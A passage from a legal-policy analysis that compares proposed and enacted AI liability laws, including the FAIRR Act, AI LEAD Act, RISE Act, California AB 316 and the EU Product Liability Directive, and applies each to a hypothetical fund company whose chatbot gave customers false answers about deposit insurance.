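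The clause may also reach further than its drafters intended. It covers every state-of-mind requirement in the federal securities laws, including the one for willful criminal violations. Read literally, it would let prosecutors convict a company of a willful crime because its policies were poor. A court would presumably avoid that result by reading "liable" to mean only civilly liable, but a drafter could prevent the problem by excluding criminal cases.

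The effect on proportionate liability is also unclear. If deemed scienter counted as knowledge under the 1995 Act, a fund company that was merely careless and 70% at fault would owe its customers $1,000,000 instead of $700,000. The 1995 Act defines a knowing violation in terms of actual knowledge, which suggests that deemed scienter would not count, but the customers could argue from the literal words of Section 7 that it does.

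The part of the sentence that imposes liability refers only to the model's acts, practices and conduct, so the phrase "any outcome resulting from the use of such model" does not create liability for every loss that follows. A fall in a share price, for example, is an outcome but violates nothing by itself. The phrase matters more to the defense, which requires a deployer to have taken reasonable steps to prevent the conduct "and outcome". A company that had tried to stop its chatbot from giving false answers might therefore also have to show that it had tried to limit the damage, for instance by contacting customers who had already received them.

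Reasonable steps "may include" establishing, maintaining and enforcing written policies designed to prevent violations. The SEC already requires investment advisers to have such policies, so their compliance departments would know the language. The bill does not state who must prove that the steps were reasonable, but courts generally put that burden on the party that benefits from an exception. The word "enforcing" would count against the fund company, because a policy of reading complaints does little if a complaint about false insurance claims sits in a log while 300 more people buy. Whether the company took reasonable steps before the complaint is harder to judge. The developer had warned of errors on questions of this kind, so a careful company would probably have tested some, but the bill does not say how many tests or what error rate would be enough.

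The last sentence of Section 7 bars any waiver of a developer's civil liability for design defects or breaches of implied warranties that lead to a securities violation. It creates no new claim, and the customers never signed a contract with the developer, so it would mainly help the fund company. Developers' licenses usually disclaim implied warranties, and warranty law, unlike most product liability law, allows recovery of purely financial losses. After paying its customers, the fund company could argue that the model was not fit for the purpose. But it would have to explain why it ignored a written warning, and persuade a court that implied warranties, which come from the law on sales of goods, apply to a hosted model.

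Section 6 is headed "Treble penalties", but it only raises the maximum penalty. A trader who earns $1,000,000 from a fake video can already be made to give up the gain and pay an SEC penalty of the same amount. Section 6 would let the penalty reach $3,000,000. It applies only to "machine-manipulated media", a term the bill takes from an intelligence law, where it means video, images and audio recordings. The fake Pentagon picture would qualify if its creator had violated the securities laws, but the outsider's 1,000 written posts about frozen withdrawals and the chatbot's text would not. It is hard to see why a forged press release should bring a smaller penalty than a forged photograph if both move the price equally.

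The bill expired without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025. AGORA's *FAIRR Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct.

### Does it blame the toolmaker?

Jack Solowey, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked the bill in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, published in The Regulatory Review. He reads it as making AI providers liable when other people use their tools to break the law. His main argument is that the provider is seldom the party that can prevent a violation at the lowest cost. A brokerage has a compliance team that knows its business, which the developer of a general-purpose model lacks. Solowey thinks even an individual with no legal training can probably prevent a violation at lower cost than the provider, because advice about one "known and specific activity" costs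 less than guarding against every violation any user might commit.

He concedes that a rule with one obvious defendant would be cheaper for courts to administer. But he expects plaintiffs and regulators to pursue the developer whenever they can, because it is better known and richer than the person who committed the violation. He also cites the economist Tyler Cowen's view that AI companies would probably go bankrupt if they were fully liable for everything their models produce.

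Solowey also argues that the bill conflicts with existing law. Product liability in most states does not cover purely financial losses, and it may excuse a maker whose customer altered the product or used it abnormally. Agency law makes a principal liable only for acts within the scope of the agent's employment. Securities law often requires intent, and the bill would deem the provider to have it. He notes that Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, interpreted the proposal as strict liability.

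The best reply to Solowey is that Section 7 mostly puts liability where he wants it. The fund company deployed the chatbot, employs the compliance staff and received the complaint. Its customers used the chatbot normally, to ask about a fund, and did not modify it. Solowey's criticism depends on reading "causes to be deployed" to include developers. That reading is possible, and he is right to worry about it, but the drafters could exclude it by adding a sentence stating that a developer does not deploy a model merely by licensing it.

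His point about individual users is also weaker for AI agents. A trader can ask a lawyer about a specific plan, but a trader who tells an agent to make money may not know what the agent will do. The developer or the business that runs the trading platform might then be better placed to stop spoofing than the person who gave the instruction.

Gensler's description seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because strict liability applies even to a careful company, while Section 7 excuses a company that can prove its care. Solowey himself explains that state-of-mind rules partly reflect whether a defendant was in a good position to avoid the harm, and a reasonable-steps defense addresses nearly the same thing. His objection to calling the conduct fraud still stands, because a company that was only careless would lose a fraud case. The scholarly argument for presuming scienter is open to the same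 objection.

### The 2026 version

Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) announced in July that he planned to reintroduce the bill, and on August 6 he and Kennedy introduced S. 5358 under the same name. The new bill seems to drop deemed scienter. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026) lists the parts of the U.S. Code that the bill cites, and the list omits both provisions that the 2023 bill's liability and penalty sections would have amended. It does include the definitions section of the 1934 Act, which new rules for brokers and dealers would need. PRIA's *FAIRR Act*, a summary from a bill-tracking service, mentions neither deemed scienter nor tripled penalties. This evidence is indirect, and a short liability clause could remain in the bill without appearing in either source.

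According to PRIA, the SEC would have 180 days to write rules on how securities issuers, brokers, dealers and some other market participants govern their use of AI. The rules would require testing, monitoring, human oversight, permissions, escalation steps and limits on what AI may do. PRIA also reports a clause clarifying that using AI does not let a firm break or avoid the securities laws.

If PRIA's summary is accurate, the sponsors have moved from punishing deployers afterward toward regulating them in advance, as Rauterberg recommended. The clause about not avoiding the law would probably have less effect than it appears to, because the fund company's best defense to a Rule 10b-5 claim over the early purchases is that nobody there had scienter, and without scienter there is no violation for AI to excuse. The governance rules could matter more. A company that left a serious complaint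 unread for months might breach an escalation rule even if nobody there meant to deceive anyone. But courts now rarely let private plaintiffs sue over a breach of an agency's rule unless Congress has provided for it, so the customers might depend on the SEC to act. PRIA's list omits investment advisers, but the fund company might still be covered, either because its own shares trade on an exchange or through the broker that distributes its funds.

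### Other designs

The other proposals start from product liability, professional responsibility or criminal fraud. This table leaves out the 2026 FAIRR Act and a House draft called the Great American AI Act, neither of which seems to contain a general rule of civil liability.

| | Who is liable | Fault required | Main defense | Remedy | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIRR Act (2023) | Whoever deploys a model or causes its deployment | Deemed | Reasonable steps | Existing securities remedies, with higher SEC penalties for fake media | None stated |
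| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in limited cases | Negligence, or none for a dangerous defect | Depends on the claim; includes obvious risks and changes made by a deployer | Damages, injunctions and legal fees; penalties in federal government suits | Overrides conflicting law but allows stronger protection |
| RISE Act | Nobody new; it protects some developers | Protection ends at recklessness | Public disclosure about the model | None | Blocks state claims against protected developers |
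| California's AB 316 | Nobody new | Whatever the claim requires | Removes one defense: that the AI acted autonomously | That of the underlying claim | Is itself state law |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act | The impersonator | Intent to defraud | Exceptions for police and intelligence agencies | Up to three years in prison, forfeiture and FTC enforcement | None stated |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers, and importers | None | Includes a defect nobody could have discovered at the time | Compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data | Leaves national contract and negligence law in place |

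#### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares a harmful AI system to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the manufacturer. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) covers much more than injuries to children. It classifies AI systems as products, which would end much of the argument over whether words can be products. It also defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury", so a saver who lost $2,000 because of an AI system could sue its developer.

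The saver could sue for negligent design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The last is a strict-liability claim, which requires no proof of carelessness. To prove negligent design, a plaintiff must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bill applies that requirement only to the negligence claim, so a plaintiff without an alternative design could try the strict-liability claim instead. The developer would answer that a chatbot with a 4% error rate on one subject is imperfect rather than dangerous.

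The developer's warning would protect the developer less under the bill than under existing product liability law, because the bill measures a warning against what an ordinary user knows. The fund company read the developer's documents, or could have, but the savers who typed the questions never saw them.

Under the bill, a deployer is liable only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, or if the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach. Otherwise the court must dismiss the deployer on request once a solvent developer is in the case. The fund company used the chatbot to answer customers' questions, as the developer intended, so it would probably be dismissed even though it ignored a complaint while 300 purchases went through. The bill therefore gives the company little reason to fix the error, though it could have done so in an afternoon. Customers could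 still sue the company under state law, but they would need a separate legal theory.

A developer could try to shift the loss back by defining the model's intended uses narrowly. If the license excluded questions about financial products, the fund company's use might count as intentional misuse. The bill makes unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, but a description of a product's purpose is not obviously such a limit.

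Businesses might also be unable to sue under the law. The headings refer to harm "to business or consumer", and a claimant can be any person, including a corporation, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals. The omission of businesses looks like a drafting mistake. Wolf River Electric, which blames a false AI Overview for its canceled contracts, would apparently have to persuade an attorney general to sue on its behalf. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, which existing victims would welcome but which would probably lead to years of litigation over retroactivity.

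#### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, took nearly the opposite approach. Her Senate bill, the *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its product makes when a licensed professional uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish a model card (a technical account of the training data, performance and limits) and the model's specification, including any hidden system prompt. It must also give professionals documentation of the model's known failures. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. If it doesn't update these documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new failure, it loses immunity for later harm that the delay causes.

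*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, names financial advisers among the professionals who would keep the duty to check AI output. This division of responsibility is sensible if advisers do check. A person with training and a duty to the client can catch an error about deposit insurance, provided the developer has disclosed that the model makes such errors.

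The immunity would not apply to the fund company's chatbot. The bill defines a "learned professional" as a licensed individual exercising independent judgment, and the customer used the chatbot without one. The immunity would mainly affect negligence and product claims. It would change little under Rule 10b-5, because a plaintiff there must prove at least recklessness and the immunity does not cover reckless conduct.

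Publicly disclosing that the model invents insurance coverage helps the developer qualify for immunity, but a plaintiff alleging recklessness could use the disclosure as evidence of what the developer knew. The definition of "error" is also strange, because it covers false output only if a reasonable developer could have foreseen that the falsehood would cause harm. Read literally, the definition would protect the developer from claims over foreseeable harm but might leave it exposed to strict-liability claims over unforeseeable harm.

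#### AB 316 and the impersonation bill

California's AB 316 is the only American measure compared here that is in force. LegiScan's *CA AB316* records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0. In a letter urging the governor to sign it, supporters argued that it merely clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be (University of San Diego, 2025). That description is fair, since a tribunal rejected Air Canada's claim about its chatbot without any such statute, and the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a bad defense without affecting good ones. The statute could still be useful if agents become autonomous enough to make that defense more plausible.

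The U.S. Senate's *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (2026) would make it a crime to pose as a real or imaginary person in a realistic AI-generated picture, video or recording with intent to defraud. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the bill, and Blunt Rochester's office reports a companion bill in the House (*Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act*, 2026). Most of this conduct is already wire fraud, which carries a much longer maximum sentence than the bill's three years, so the criminal offense adds little.

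The civil part may be more useful. It treats an impersonation as a breach of an FTC rule, which would let the agency go to court for civil penalties and for money for victims. The agency has found it difficult to get that money since *AMG Capital Management*. But the FTC would have to prove intent to defraud, which it does not have to do in an ordinary deception case. The bill also does not cover written impersonation, so the outsider who posted under invented names would not be covered unless he had also made faces or voices for them.

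#### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a discussion draft of a much larger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its subtitle on fraud has sections on financial crimes involving AI and on AI impersonation of federal officials. The subtitle shares its name and these subjects with the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a 2025 House bill that would raise the maximum penalties for several existing kinds of fraud when the offender uses AI. Higher penalties may deter people who knowingly commit fraud, but they don't address falsehoods that nobody intended.

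The draft's safety rules contain a better idea for dealing with intent. They define catastrophic risk to include conduct by a model, without meaningful human oversight, that would be theft "by false pretense" if a person had done it. A court would not have to decide whether the model had intent, only how the same conduct would be treated if a human had done it. But the definition covers only foreseeable risks of more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

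Another section would preempt state laws on AI model development. AB 316 mainly governs what a defendant may argue in court, but it applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI, so a developer could contend that the federal law preempts part of it.

#### The EU Product Liability Directive

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the revised directive into national law. People can be compensated for medically recognized psychological harm, but according to the preamble, pure economic loss alone should not lead to liability.

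Even a customer physically injured by following a chatbot's false answer might have trouble winning a claim. The directive treats software as a product, but its preamble says that information is not one. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the older directive, a reader was hurt after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer would cite that case, while the victim would reply that the chatbot is software that malfunctioned, not a page of fixed text.

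The directive's rules on evidence would be worth copying. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has presented a plausible case. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if the victim shows that the presumed fact is likely. The company can rebut the presumption. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help victims with fault-based claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A saver misled about an investment must therefore rely mainly on national law and financial regulation. Article 5 of the EU AI Act would seldom help a saver misled by an honest mistake.

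### The fund example under each law

None of the four pending Senate bills appears to have left committee by early December 2026. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* and *RISE Act of 2025* each show a bill that the Senate referred to committee and has not taken up since. Each of the four will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Probable result |
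|---|---|---|
| FAIRR Act (2023) | Lapsed in January 2025 | Fund company has scienter for all 500 purchases unless it proves reasonable steps |
| FAIRR Act (2026) | Senate Banking Committee | SEC could act over poor testing or handling of complaints; customers' claims probably unchanged |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate Judiciary Committee | Developer could owe up to $1,000,000; fund company probably dismissed |
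| RISE Act | Senate Commerce Committee | No immunity, because no licensed professional was involved |
| AB 316 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Fund company cannot blame the chatbot's autonomy; customers must still prove negligence |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act | Senate Commerce Committee | No liability; nobody posed as anyone or intended fraud |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | No liability under the safety rules; the loss is a thousandth of the $1 billion threshold |
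| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after December 9, 2026 | No compensation, because the loss is purely financial |

The 2023 FAIRR Act would help the customers less than the first row suggests. The same-session buyers, who have the best evidence of reliance, have the strongest claims. Deemed scienter would raise those claims from $420,000 to $700,000, but they would fall back to $420,000 if the company proved that its precautions were reasonable until the complaint arrived. Under either rule, the figure would be zero if a court decided that rising interest rates, and not the false answer, had caused the loss.

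The AI LEAD Act avoids most of those problems because it requires only that the defect or carelessness be a "proximate cause" of the harm, which broadly means that the harm was foreseeable. The loss of a saver who wanted insurance but ended up in an uninsured fund fits that description fairly well. But under the bill, the company that issued the warning would pay the damages, and courts would usually dismiss the claims against the company that ignored it.

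The results change if the outsider's 1,000 posts caused the harm. He is liable under existing law, and none of the bills would make him easier to find. The AI LEAD Act would also let individual savers who sold in panic sue the model's developer, because it covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. A court might well find it foreseeable that someone would use a language model to write fake complaints. The AI LEAD Act comes closest of all these measures to what Solowey feared from the FAIRR Act.

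### What a drafter has to decide

A statute could hold the deployer, the developer or both liable. The cheapest-preventer test usually favors liability for the deployer, with a separate duty for the developer where many deployers share the same error. The 2023 FAIRR Act handles deployers reasonably well but developers badly, and the AI LEAD Act does the reverse, so a statute that combined the FAIRR Act's rule for deployers with the AI LEAD Act's design claim against developers would be better than either bill. Courts could then divide the loss by percentage of responsibility, as they do under the 1995 Act.

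The drafter must also decide whether to classify the wrong as fraud. Keeping the scienter requirement protects honest companies but leaves the first 200 buyers with almost nothing. Deeming scienter to exist makes the statute quick to draft because every existing fraud rule then applies, but those rules are harsh on a company that was only careless. A separate civil wrong with a reasonable-care defense, modeled on Section 12(a)(2), would avoid both problems. It would be more work to draft because it would need its own rules on damages and time limits, but it seems the fairest of the three.

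Much would depend on what "reasonable steps" means. An open standard can keep up with technology, but companies learn what it requires only by being sued. Detailed rules are more predictable, but a company can satisfy them on paper while its chatbot keeps misleading people. The two FAIRR bills suggest a compromise in which the SEC would list minimum precautions. A company that had actually followed them would be presumed to have taken reasonable steps, unless it knew of a specific falsehood and did nothing.

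A deadline for dealing with specific complaints would make that exception easier to apply. The RISE Act's 30 days may suit a developer revising technical documents, but it is far too long for a company that only needs to block one answer. Suppose the statute allowed seven days and the 300 later purchases occurred at a steady five a day for 60 days. The company would have a defense for the first 35 purchases, worth $70,000, and would owe the remaining $530,000.

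A right to sue is of little use to customers who lost $2,000 unless they can bring a class action or recover legal fees, and the AI LEAD Act provides for both. Public enforcement costs victims less but depends on an agency's budget and priorities. For investments, the simplest remedy would let the buyer return the shares for the purchase price. A saver who paid $20,000 for shares now worth $18,000 would recover the $2,000 without having to prove what moved the bond market. Buyers might wait to see whether the fund recovered before complaining, so the right would need a short time limit.

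The scope of the statute affects how much of the securities model a drafter can use. A statute limited to securities can rely on an existing regulator and decades of decisions about what counts as material. But it would not help Jake Moffatt, who lost money on a plane ticket for much the same reason the savers lost money on a fund. A general statute would cover both, but it would have to work without a market price or a specialist agency. Either statute should cover text, which is the most common output of a language model but is left out of the definitions in the FAIRR penalty clause and the AI Fraud Accountability Act.

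Finally, Congress would have to choose between setting a minimum standard and displacing state law. Developers sell the same model in every state and can reasonably complain about fifty standards of care. But the claims that best fit a chatbot's mistake, negligent misrepresentation and consumer protection, are mostly state law. If Congress replaced them with a statute that kept the scienter requirement, the 200 early buyers would be worse off.
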